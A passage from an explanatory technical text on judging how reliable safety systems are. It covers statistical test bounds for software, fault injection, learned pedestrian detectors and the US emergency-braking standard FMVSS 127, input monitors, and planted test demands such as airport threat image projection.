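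Salako and Zhao then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs. In one example, the assessor sees a 5 per cent chance of clustering and has some prior confidence that the PFD is below 0.0001. As tests pass without failure, the lowest confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

A very long run without failure can be better evidence of a faulty test than of good software. Software with a PFD of 0.00005 would meet the target, yet it has only a 0.7 per cent chance of passing 100,000 independent tests. Much worse software would almost certainly pass them all if the tests could only all pass or all fail together.

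The fall towards zero depends on placing all the doubt in the worst possible position, so it is more a warning than an estimate. Preliminary results suggest that the fall is much less severe if the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults. The model also does not allow for dependence that changes over time, for example because demands are harder in some seasons. Testers can reduce the doubt directly by running a deliberately broken version of the software through the same rig. If the rig does not report failures, its earlier passes are only weak evidence that the software works.

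### Testing the parts separately

Testers often cannot assemble the whole system for thousands of tests, so Bishop and Povyakalo derived a bound that uses tests of individual components without assuming that the components fail independently. An assessor lists every minimal set of components whose joint failure would defeat the system, adds up the failure-free tests on the components in each set, and takes the lowest total, N<sub>min</sub>. At 99 per cent confidence, the PFD of the system is at most about 4.6/N<sub>min</sub>.

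EDF's strain alarm is a chain of two devices, a detector and an alarm unit, and EDF tested each about 3,000 times. The chain fails if either device fails, so N<sub>min</sub> is 3,000 and, if the tests were representative, the bound for the chain is about 0.0015. Calculating a bound for each device and adding the two would give 0.003, which is unnecessarily cautious because two devices that were both as bad as their bounds allow would be very unlikely to pass all their tests.

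For three channels of which two must work, the method requires more tests if the channels run different programs than if they run identical copies. Showing a PFD of 0.001 takes about 2,300 tests of each different program, or 6,900 in all, but only about 4,600 in total for identical copies. In the worst case, two of the different programs share a fault that the third lacks, so tests of the third do not help find it. Needing fewer tests does not make identical copies safer.

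For less regular systems, dividing the tests well among the components can support a stronger reliability claim. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) gives an example with five components and about 20,000 tests, where the best division raised N<sub>min</sub> from 6,667 to 8,000. It gave 40 per cent of the tests to the one component whose failure alone could make the system fail, and no tests to one of the others.

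These bounds cover only software faults within the components. Testing each component separately, however many times, would not reveal a mismatch between them, such as the different ranges of the level transmitter and logic unit, so some end-to-end tests are still necessary.

### The dispute over software PFDs

Safety standards rely mainly on how developers work. IEC 61508 sets out techniques for each safety integrity level, and the aviation standard DO-178C lists 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least. The UK nuclear regulator took a similar position in the 1990s. It held that no predictive analysis could show that software met a numerical reliability target, and that no testing method was well enough proven to show this either. It looked instead for a correct specification, recognised standards, independent checking, thorough tests, control of changes and an independent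 assessment of the finished product.

Littlewood and colleagues accept that good development matters but object that nobody knows how much reliability it produces. A standard may drop some requirements for less critical software, but the effect on the probability of failure on demand is generally unpredictable. They argue that a safety case for reactor protection should include a direct measurement of software reliability. Defenders of the process-based approach can reply that testing supports only modest claims and depends on a demand profile that may be a guess.

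Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, tried to connect the two kinds of evidence. They suggest that good development gives an assessor confidence that software has no dangerous faults at all. If the probability of this is P, and faulty software fails on a fraction q of demands, the chance of surviving n demands is:

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

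However large n becomes, this never falls below P. Combining such a belief with test results can have a large effect. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the software has no dangerous faults, and it passes 4,603 random demands. Even for the least favourable value of q, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 0.0000085. If the assessor had instead started by assuming that all PFDs were equally likely, the chance would be about 0.00022, some 25 times higher.

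The main question is whether anyone can justify the 90 per cent. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 similarly developed systems they would expect ever to fail, and checking how many such systems have run without failures. They presented these methods as a plan for experiments and acknowledged that both have weaknesses.

The UK nuclear industry already combines the two approaches. EDF first assesses the manufacturer's development process, then adds independent evidence that may include statistical tests. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, an exchange among safety engineers, Bishop (2020) cited the industry's use of such tests in response to the claim that they are only abstract theory. A research review for ONR, the current UK nuclear regulator, found that other high-risk industries typically use no more advanced methods, and that only the space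 industry takes a comparably advanced probabilistic approach.

A PFD for software has a clear meaning if it comes with a demand profile, and tests can support values down to about 0.0001. Lower figures depend mostly on judgements about the developers' work, and safety cases should present them as judgements.

### Code that runs only after an error

Many programs contain their own low-demand safety functions, such as code that runs only when a disk is full, a message fails to arrive or a sensor stops responding. Random demands may hardly ever trigger this code. If one demand in 10,000 coincides with the loss of a sensor, 4,603 random demands have only a 37 per cent chance of including at least one such case.

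Yuan, Luo, Zhuang and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined 198 randomly selected failures that users had reported in five distributed systems, which store or process data across many computers. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access. In 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that should not have been fatal and then handled it incorrectly. Some of the error-handling code was empty or only wrote a message to a log. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the faults behind 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures. The systems were not safety systems, and the sample contained only failures that users had reported, so the percentages may not apply to a reactor or a chemical plant. But in any software, faults in code that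 rarely runs can stay hidden until that code is needed.

In practice, testers cause the error deliberately, which is called fault injection. In about 10 per cent of its tests of the strain alarm's detector, EDF simulated a broken wire, cut the power, or switched it off and on again. Similar faults in some tests of the alarm unit showed that it took longer than expected to restart after losing power. EDF accepted the delay and noted it in the operating instructions.

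Injecting faults distorts the demand profile, so testers should count the results of those tests separately. If a device passes 300 tests with injected faults, its chance of failing when such a fault is present is below about 0.015, at 99 per cent confidence. If such faults accompany 1 per cent of real demands, they add at most 0.00015 to the PFD. Without injection, 3,000 random demands would include only about 30 of these cases, and the limit on their contribution to the PFD would be ten times higher.

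Operators can test more of the system with a planned failover exercise, in which they switch off the main computer and check that a standby takes over. Unlike replaying a test on unchanged code, repeating this exercise is useful because conditions around the code change. The standby's data may fall out of date, its passwords may expire, or the workload may exceed its capacity. Such faults accumulate between exercises much as hidden failures do in a valve, and the λτ/2 formula can be used to estimate roughly how often the standby will be unavailable. If a standby becomes unusable once in five years on average, yearly exercises leave it unavailable about 10 per cent of the time, and quarterly exercises about 2.5 per cent.

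An exercise can cause an outage, so it is sensible to try it first on a test system, then run it at a quiet hour with staff ready to switch back. It should also last a realistic length of time, because a ten-minute exercise will not reveal that a standby fills its disk after an hour.

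## When the detector is learned from data

Engineers can write down the temperatures and pressures at which a reactor should shut down, but nobody can write a comparable rule for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. Developers instead collect labelled examples and run a training procedure that adjusts a program to bring its outputs as close to the labels as it can. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from aviation, railways and the car industry, points out that data largely determine how such a program behaves, unlike conventional software, which follows written instructions.

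Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent, commonly relies on learned detectors. Drivers use the brakes on every trip and would notice if they were failing, so a hidden failure is more likely in the part that triggers AEB.

### Four ways to miss a demand

The threshold may be too high. If an AEB system brakes only for objects with a pedestrian score of at least 0.8, it will not brake for a person in dark clothing who scores 0.7, even though every component is working as designed.

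The demand may also be unlike the training data. Delseny and colleagues divide a trained model's errors into three kinds. Approximation error arises because the chosen type of model cannot represent the right rule exactly, estimation error because the training examples are only a sample of the possible inputs, and optimisation error because the training procedure may settle on a poor solution. Estimation error is the most likely cause of problems when the surroundings change. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, a 2025 review by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, cites software for finding polyps in medical images. The software found significantly fewer polyps when the hospital or the lighting changed, even though its developers had used training methods intended to prevent this.

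Inputs can drift after testing ends. A windscreen gradually gets scratched, or electric scooters become common in a city where the developers recorded hardly any.

Finally, somebody may change a component upstream of the detector. CollisionWeek's *Tesla Model Y First to Pass NHTSA's New ADAS Pass/Fail Tests* (2026) reports that the cameras and radar sensors behind driver-assistance systems typically need recalibration after collision repairs. If a repairer leaves a camera one degree out of line, the detector will misplace a pedestrian 50 metres away by almost 0.9 metres. That may be enough to make a pedestrian in the car's path appear to be outside it.

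Rerunning the original tests will often miss these faults. If the developers replay recorded images, the test bypasses the misaligned camera, and the images include none of the new scooters.

### What 3,000 demands without a miss can support

By the formula for failure-free tests, a detector that flags all of 3,000 randomly chosen demands has a miss rate of at most 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That limit holds only for the mix of demands in the test. Suppose that 150 of the 3,000 were pedestrians on unlit roads. Those 150 successes alone support a limit of only 2 per cent. If all real demands were of this type, the limit for the same detector would therefore be twenty times as high.

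A partial shift weakens the claim in proportion. The test results are consistent with a detector that misses 2 per cent of pedestrians on unlit roads and detects all others. Its overall miss rate would be 2 per cent multiplied by the share of real demands that occur on unlit roads.

| Share of real demands on unlit roads | 95% upper bound on the overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5%, as in the test | 0.1% |
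| 20% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 100% | 2% |

Testers who expect such a shift can restore the 0.1 per cent limit by testing about 3,000 pedestrians on unlit roads. They cannot do this for every combination of conditions, such as a pedestrian in the dark, in the rain and half hidden by a parked van. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 3,000 times would take more than 3 million demands, so someone has to judge which combinations matter.

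Few learned detectors would get through 3,000 varied demands without a miss. If one misses 30, or 1 per cent, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1.4 per cent. But if 15 of those misses are among the 150 pedestrians on unlit roads, the detector misses 10 per cent of those pedestrians and only 0.5 per cent of everyone else. Readers can't work out from the overall rate what would happen if the mix changed, so a test report should also give the number of cases and misses for each subtype that might become more common.

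### Why higher recall can leave people less protected

A lower threshold raises a detector's recall, the share of real demands that it flags, but also causes more spurious activations. This drawback is greatest when real demands are rare. Suppose that a car needs emergency braking once in ten years and passes 100 harmless objects a day that its detector has to assess, such as parked cars and road signs. The detector then assesses 365,000 harmless objects for each real demand. If it brakes for one in 100,000 of them, the driver experiences about four spurious activations in ten years. If a more sensitive setting raises this to one in 10,000, the driver experiences one about every three months.

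Some drivers will then switch the system off if they can. In an invented example, the system misses 10 per cent of demands at its original setting, and 1 per cent of drivers have switched it off. The chance that a demand gets no response is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10, or 10.9 per cent. The sensitive setting misses only 4 per cent of demands, but if 10 per cent of drivers switch the system off, the chance rises to 13.6 per cent. Once more than about 7 per cent of drivers switch it off, the sensitive setting leaves more demands without a response than the original did.

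People do disable safeguards, as the closed sprinkler valves show, though not always because of false alarms. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in an American trucking publication, reports that many truck drivers complained to regulators about false braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve. In May 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks, which were the subject of 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane.

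A spurious shutdown usually leaves a chemical plant in a safe state, but a truck that stops in moving traffic may be hit from behind. AEB designers therefore cannot have the system act every time the evidence is unclear, as designers of shutdown systems often can.

### The US standard for emergency braking

In May 2024 NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) established FMVSS 127, which sets performance requirements for AEB on new cars and light trucks. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a continuously updated but unofficial online copy, sets out the tests in which a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead of it.

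| Vehicle ahead | Speed of tested car, driver not braking | Speed of tested car, driver also braking |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10 to 80 km/h | 70 to 100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h | 70 to 100 km/h |
| Travelling at the same speed, then braking | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

The tester can choose any speed within the ranges, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the system to a few known cases. In the last test, the gap can be from 12 to 40 metres, and the vehicle ahead brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g (one g is the acceleration of a falling object).

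The pedestrian tests use adult and child mannequins. The *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* from 4activeSystems, which supplies test equipment, lists tests in which the pedestrian crosses from either side, stands in the car's path or walks along it. Testers run trials in daylight, in darkness with low beams, and in darkness with high beams. The car must not touch the mannequin.

AEB must also brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, although the collision-avoidance tests go no higher than 100 km/h. The standard does not require a car to stop in time at 145 km/h, when it has 2.1 times the kinetic energy it has at 100. For pedestrians, AEB must operate between 10 and 73 km/h.

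The tests for false activation use two scenarios. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two vehicles outside its path. Any automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce. These tests can catch a serious design fault, but they cannot measure how often false braking will occur on the road. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system brakes for fewer than one in 100,000 harmless objects, testers would need to try about 300,000 varied objects without a single false activation.

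The standard also limits how a driver can disable the safeguard. Manufacturers may not fit a general off switch, except in police vehicles. They may let AEB turn off in a few situations, such as when the driver selects a towing mode. In most cases it must return to its normal setting the next time someone starts the car, so a driver cannot leave it off indefinitely, as someone might leave a sprinkler valve closed. AEB must also check itself continuously for malfunctions, including blocked sensors, and warn the driver if it can no longer meet the requirements.

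This makes a low rate of false braking more important, because drivers annoyed by it cannot easily avoid it. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) quotes the head of the main carmakers' association predicting that the rule would "endlessly" frustrate drivers. The association's members opposed the rule, but the concern is reasonable.

### What track tests leave out

The standard specifies weather, light and road conditions closely so that different testers get the same result. This matters because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and a regulator who disputes a certificate needs a repeatable test. However, these limits mean the track tests omit many conditions in which drivers need AEB.

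| Condition on the track | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|
| At least 2,000 lux of light, or at most 0.2 lux | Dusk, and streets with lamps at night |
| No driving towards or away from a low sun | Commuting at sunrise or sunset |
| No rain, fog or smoke | Bad weather |
| Dry, even road with a slope of at most 1% | Wet roads, potholes and hills |
| Straight path | Bends |
| Nothing overhead, and no other objects within 7.4 metres of the path except those in the test | Bridges, guardrails and parked cars |
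| Clean sensors, and original tyres at the recommended pressure | Dirt on the camera, worn or soft tyres |

The tests with another vehicle take place only in daylight, so they do not include a car broken down on an unlit road. They also omit overhead bridges and guardrails on bends, which are among the things truck drivers blame for false braking. FMVSS 127 does not apply to heavy trucks, but car drivers encounter the same bridges and guardrails.

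Some of these gaps concern the brakes and tyres as much as the detector. On a dry track, a car travelling at 100 km/h can brake at 0.9 g and stop in about 44 metres. On a wet road that allows only 0.5 g, a car that starts braking 44 metres from a stopped car will still be doing about 66 km/h when it hits, even if the detector flags the danger at the same distance as in the test. Testing a shutdown valve with no pressure in the pipe has the same problem.

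The number of runs also limits what a track test can show. Even for track conditions, twenty random runs without a collision would rule out only failure rates above 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Manufacturers can run far more tests than a regulator, and can add rain, bends and clutter that the standard leaves out.

### Results on the track and on the road

NHTSA also tests cars for its New Car Assessment Program, which gives buyers safety ratings. In May 2026 the 2026 Tesla Model Y became the first model to pass the programme's new driver-assistance tests, which include braking for pedestrians, according to Reuters' *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests* (2026). The result applies to cars built on or after 12 November 2025. The ratings are separate from the mandatory standards, so passing does not show that the car complies with FMVSS 127.

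CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), however, reports that AEB systems in 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests. Poor performance in the dark is especially serious for pedestrians, because more than three quarters of fatal pedestrian collisions in the United States happen in poor light, according to figures from the 2024 rulemaking quoted in *Сотни жизней под угрозой* (2026) on the Russian motoring site 110km.ru.

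Crash records show a similar pattern. In 2022 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found that cars with pedestrian AEB had about 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than comparable cars without it, but she found no evidence of a benefit in the dark on roads without street lights. In earlier work, she had found that rear-end crashes were about half as common for cars with both AEB and a collision warning. The institute's president, David Harkey, said that it asked NHTSA to require detection in the dark because of its research on existing systems (quoted in Carrier Management, 2024).

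If AEB prevents half of the rear-end crashes that would otherwise occur, its probability of failure on demand is roughly 0.5. Even SIL 1, the least demanding level, requires a probability below 0.1. The comparison is rough because some of the remaining crashes were physically unavoidable by the time the danger appeared, and AEB may have made others less severe. Still, it shows that a safeguard can save many lives as a backup to an attentive driver without being reliable enough to replace one.

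The standard's future is uncertain. In 2024 NHTSA described the technology as "mature enough" to require. Carmakers sued in January 2025, calling the rule "practically impossible with available technology", as Claims Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025) reported. They objected mainly to the requirement to avoid collisions at up to 100 km/h. Harris and colleagues write that the court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule.

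On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency completes the rulemaking, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. According to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, the proposal also clarifies the permitted tolerances in test speeds and adds procedures to check that AEB can detect a malfunction and warn the driver.

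NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports the group's complaint that the same government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year, so a delay helps manufacturers but reduces safety. Keeping the difficult tests while allowing more time at least maintains the pressure to improve performance in the dark.

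### Weighting test results by use

A track programme with equal numbers of day and night runs gives a misleading average if real demands come mostly at night. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, proposed a method that keeps the test results separate from the frequency of use. They divide all possible inputs into small cells. For each cell i they estimate w<sub>i</sub>, the share of real inputs that fall in it, and p<sub>i</sub>, the chance that the model misclassifies an input from it. The overall chance of an error is the sum over all cells:

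Chance of error = w<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>m</sub>p<sub>m</sub>

A pedestrian detector assessed in just three large cells might miss 0.1 per cent of people in daylight, 1 per cent on lit streets at night and 20 per cent on unlit roads. If these conditions account for 90, 9 and 1 per cent of demands, the overall miss rate is 0.38 per cent. If the shares change to 80, 15 and 5 per cent, it rises to 1.23 per cent. The assessor can calculate this threefold increase without new tests.

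Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a problem set by Siemens Mobility, in which a model has to classify points in a square. The points could stand for traffic lights, with red mistaken for green as the dangerous error. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the square into 62,500 cells, each slightly narrower than the shortest distance between two data points with different labels. All points in a cell should then have the same correct label.
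2. Estimate how often real inputs will fall in each cell by spreading a little probability around every point in a set of operating data.
3. Feed random points from each cell to the model and count its errors. If a cell turns out to contain points with different labels, assume the worst and set its error rate to 100 per cent.
4. Multiply and add the estimates, and combine their uncertainties into an upper confidence bound for the whole model.

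The difficulty is greatest in cells without data, where nobody knows the correct label. Dong and colleagues have the model classify random points from each such cell and take its most common answer as correct. They assume that the model does better than random guessing in every cell, but if it is consistently wrong in one, the method will record no errors there. Unfamiliar demands are likely to fall in cells without data, so a safety assessor should get people to label samples from those cells or treat the cells as failures.

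The method also assumes that the data represent real use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect balanced training sets instead, with similar numbers of examples in each category. Balanced data can still provide the error rates, but the weights have to come from elsewhere, such as records of normal operation.

Even a picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible versions, so Dong and colleagues estimate the frequency of use from a much smaller set of features that summarise each image. This makes the calculation feasible, but a summary can leave out the detail that makes a pedestrian hard to detect. They tried their methods on a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground vehicle, which is a useful demonstration but provides far less evidence than years of service would.

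For a safeguard, the weights and error rates should cover only real demands. If the assessor includes every harmless image, images of empty roads will dominate the weighted average, and it will barely change when the detector misses a pedestrian.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Developers can add a monitor, a second program that checks whether each input resembles the training data. A common approach is to compare the trained model's internal values for a new image with its values for the training images. If they differ too much, the monitor triggers a fallback, such as asking a doctor to examine a scan or slowing a driverless vehicle.

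Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend such monitors because ordinary tests often use images held out from the original dataset, which are the same kinds of images as those in the training set. A monitor checks the inputs that arrive in service and doesn't need them to be labelled. The developers first identify each input or intermediate result that could lead to a dangerous error, then choose and test a monitor for it, and keep logs to investigate what it missed. A system with several sources of data may need several monitors.

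The monitor is also a detector with a threshold, so it has misses and false alarms too. Suppose 2 per cent of demands are unfamiliar, and the main detector misses 40 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 1.78 per cent. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the unfamiliar demands, with a fallback that always works, reduces this to 1.14 per cent if its misses are independent of the main detector's. If the main detector misses every unfamiliar demand that the monitor fails to flag, the rate is 1.38 per cent. In both cases, most of the remaining misses are familiar demands that the main detector scored too low, which the monitor is not designed to find.

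Frequent false alarms are as much of a problem in the monitor as in the main detector. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary situations and a car meets 100 of them a day, the monitor triggers the fallback about once a day. People will soon ignore a warning that appears that often, or look for a way to disable it.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest testing a monitor on artificially altered data. This takes little effort, but a monitor that recognises blurred or noisy images may not recognise a new type of camera or a different group of patients. They made no new measurements, and say that researchers do not yet fully understand where these methods work. They also note that another researcher has questioned the reported accuracy of many detectors for adversarial inputs, which are inputs deliberately altered to mislead a model. Developers should test a monitor on natural changes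 of the kind they expect before relying on it, and keep those examples out of its design and tuning.

### What standards and laws require

Safety standards were slow to accommodate learned components. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, observe that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI for correcting faults. Every learned detector has an explicit probability of failing to meet a safety requirement, and in their view the functional safety standards of the time ruled out designs with such a probability, as well as learning during operation.

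They suggest five ways to make learned components acceptable:

- Put an independent safety monitor around the learned component.
- Use several components with different models, training data or inputs.
- Assess and document the training process.
- Measure the rate of dangerous failures.
- Rely on a record of successful use.

An independent monitor built with conventional methods is attractive because the learned component no longer has to meet the safety standard itself. This works well if a simple measurement can reveal the danger, such as a machine approaching the edge of its permitted area. It works less well for a pedestrian detector, because the monitor needs its own way of recognising pedestrians to catch those the detector misses. Several models may all fail on the same difficult demands, as several conventional programs may, especially if the models' training data have the same gaps.

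ISO and IEC's technical report TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. It offers guidance but sets no requirements. The two bodies planned to follow it with a technical specification, TS 22440. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, which went to a vote in autumn 2026, leaves most of the detail on AI to such documents.

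The European Union has gone further in law. Its Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires independent assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. That wording clearly covers a component that keeps learning in service, but it is less clear whether it covers a detector that the manufacturer trains once and freezes. Delseny and colleagues limited their analysis of certification to frozen models, as a reasonable first step. Freezing a model makes testing much simpler because the version in service is the one the testers examined, but the inputs can still change.

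### When to test again

Like other software, a frozen detector does not wear out, so there is little reason to retest the model on a fixed schedule. Its test results stop applying when the model or its inputs change, so those are the times to test again.

| Trigger | What the old results no longer show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | How the model handles any kind of demand | Repeat the full tests and add fresh demands |
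| New threshold | The rates of misses and false alarms | Recalculate both from saved scores, then test the whole chain |
| New input source, such as a replacement camera | How well the detector works with the images it now receives | Test with live inputs from the new source |
| Measured drift | How often each kind of demand occurs | Reweight the old results and test the subtypes that have grown |

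Retraining requires the most work. Morikawa and Matsubara explain that engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining to particular parts of a model, so they have to validate the whole system again. A retrained model can perform better overall and still have new faults. If the old model missed 30 of 3,000 demands and the new one misses 20, those 20 may include 12 that the old model caught. Comparing the two models case by case would reveal these new misses.

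Developers need fresh demands because, if they keep testing new models on the same set, one will eventually pass by luck. A model with a true miss rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 random demands without a miss. If the developers try 20 such models whose faults are unrelated, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. They can use the old set to choose a model, but to support a claim about its miss rate they need demands they did not use to choose it.

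A new threshold takes less work to test if the developers have saved the score for every test case, because they can count the misses and false alarms at any threshold without running the detector again. They should still check that the equipment in service is using the new threshold. Saved scores are of little use after a camera repair, so a technician has to put a target in front of the car to confirm that the detector locates it correctly.

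Developers need to check for drift regularly because no single event will alert them to it. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of the test demands were pedestrians on unlit roads. Suppose that reviewers later label a random sample of 500 pedestrian encounters from normal driving and find 60, or 12 per cent, on unlit roads. At the old share, they would have expected about 25, and the number would rarely differ from that by more than 10 by chance. If demands have shifted in the same way, the supported limit on the miss rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.24 per cent. If the safety case requires 0.1 per cent, the developers have to test more pedestrians on unlit roads or restrict where the system operates.

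The reviewers' sample shows only how ordinary encounters have changed. Real demands may have a different mix, and they are too rare for testers to detect drift in them quickly. Even a small shift in the inputs, such as a new style of reflective clothing, may sharply increase the miss rate, though a large shift may leave it unchanged. A reported miss or a cluster of false activations should therefore prompt a retest even when the measured inputs look normal.

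## Planting test demands in live operation

A detector that passed every test before entering service can still fail later, so operators also need to test it during operation. The faults such a test can reveal depend on where the test starts in the chain from sensor to response and where it ends.

### Four ways to exercise a working detector

A heartbeat is a small, harmless signal that the operator sends through the system at regular intervals, with a warning to staff if it fails to arrive. For a monitor that reads computer logs, a program might write a marked record into the logs every ten minutes and check that the monitor received it. Suppose the log feed breaks twice a year and staff notice only at a monthly check. Each break then lasts about 15 days on average, so the monitor receives no logs for 8 per cent of the time. The heartbeat cuts this to about 0.002 per cent, plus the time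 for repairs. But it shows only that records arrive, and the monitor might still fail to recognise a dangerous one.

Operators can also replay recorded incidents and check that the detector raises an alarm. This tests the current model and threshold, but not the live inputs if the recording is fed straight into the model. The recordings include only incidents that somebody noticed, which were probably easier to detect than those everyone missed.

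A planted demand is an artificial danger that testers insert among live inputs, usually without telling the people who must respond. It resembles fault injection, except that testers imitate a danger instead of causing an error. If it enters at the sensor and the response runs to completion, it tests the whole chain.

In a random review, people examine a sample of the cases the detector passed as harmless. Because these cases are real, the review can reveal a danger that nobody thought to record or plant. Some operators combine methods. OpenAI, for example, uses both random sampling and incident replays for its AI agents.

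| Method | Do inputs arrive? | Does the detector recognise danger? | Do people respond? | Can it reveal unforeseen dangers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Yes, if it starts at the source | No | No | No |
| Replay of incidents | Only if it starts at the source | Yes, for past incidents | Rarely | No |
| Planted demands | Only if they start at the source | Yes, for the kinds planted | Yes, if nobody warns them | No |
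| Random review | No | It may find single misses | No | Yes, if the sample includes one |

### How little a random sample shows about rare events

Suppose that a monitor examines a million records, of which ten are incidents, and misses all ten. Reviewers then check a random 5 per cent of the records, or 50,000. The sample has a 95 per cent chance of omitting any given incident, so it has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) of omitting all ten, in which case the reviewers would not discover that the monitor had missed any. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one incident, they would have to check about 259,000 records.

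A sample of passed records that contains no incidents puts only a loose upper limit on the number of misses. If 50,000 sampled records all prove harmless, the formula for failure-free tests lets us be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 60 in every million passed records are incidents. If a monitor had caught 90 incidents in a million records, another 60 might still have got past it, so its miss rate could be as high as 40 per cent. These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every incident they see.

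Planted demands give a much tighter limit for far less work. If testers plant 300 and the monitor flags them all, its miss rate for such demands is at most about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The 300 add only 0.03 per cent to the million records. However, the limit applies only to demands like the planted ones. If a fifth of real incidents are of a kind that nobody planted, the monitor could miss all of them and still get the same test result.

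Reviewers can improve their chances of finding missed incidents by concentrating on records that scored just below the threshold. If eight of the ten missed incidents are among the 10,000 highest-scoring passed records, reviewers can find those eight by checking a fifth as many records as in the 5 per cent sample. A small random sample is still worth keeping, because it could catch incidents like the other two, which the monitor scored lower.

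### Fictional weapons in X-ray images

Airport security screeners look at thousands of X-ray images of bags and hardly ever see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), which adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener should flag the bag, and then learns that the threat was fictional. The system records each response and calculates the screener's hit rate, the share of projected threats detected. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before returning to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

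Scores for individual screeners are noisy. Suppose the minimum hit rate is 80 per cent and each screener sees 50 projected threats a month. A screener who detects 88 per cent in the long run would fall below the minimum about one month in 30, while one who detects 75 per cent would pass about one month in four. The hit rate also ignores false alarms, so a screener could raise it by flagging more harmless bags.

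The 88 per cent is the average that Riz à Porta and colleagues found at one European airport. They asked 51 of its screeners to rate 600 TIP images for realism. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found the screeners considered 34 per cent unrealistic. Sometimes the projected object seemed to pass through something else in the bag, or lay at an odd angle to neatly packed contents. Other images showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The problem was mostly with loose items in trays, where 65 per cent of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8 per cent for bags and suitcases.

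Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the hit rate is likely to overstate how well screeners detect real threats. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught only about 82 per cent of the realistic ones, which means a miss rate of 18 per cent rather than 12. That error would be substantial, but the programme would still be useful. The scores are more trustworthy for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real bombs would get through, because screeners who do well on TIP also tend to do well in a separate certification test.

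Airports could project more of the threats into bags and fewer onto trays. They should still project some onto trays, because screeners might otherwise pay less attention to trays. Airports could also prepare and check whole images in advance, but this works only where the screener cannot see that the bag on the belt differs from the one in the image.

The planting system can itself fail without anyone noticing. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined TIP records from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for screening at US airports. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14 per cent of airports reported no TIP results. TSA officials said the software had been incompatible with some new X-ray machines, so staff had turned projection off for an extended period. Some older machines could not upload their results automatically,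 and nobody had sent them in by hand. TSA had no process for checking that every airport had reported. An automatic check that the tests were running, such as an alert when a machine goes a day without projecting a threat, would have exposed both problems.

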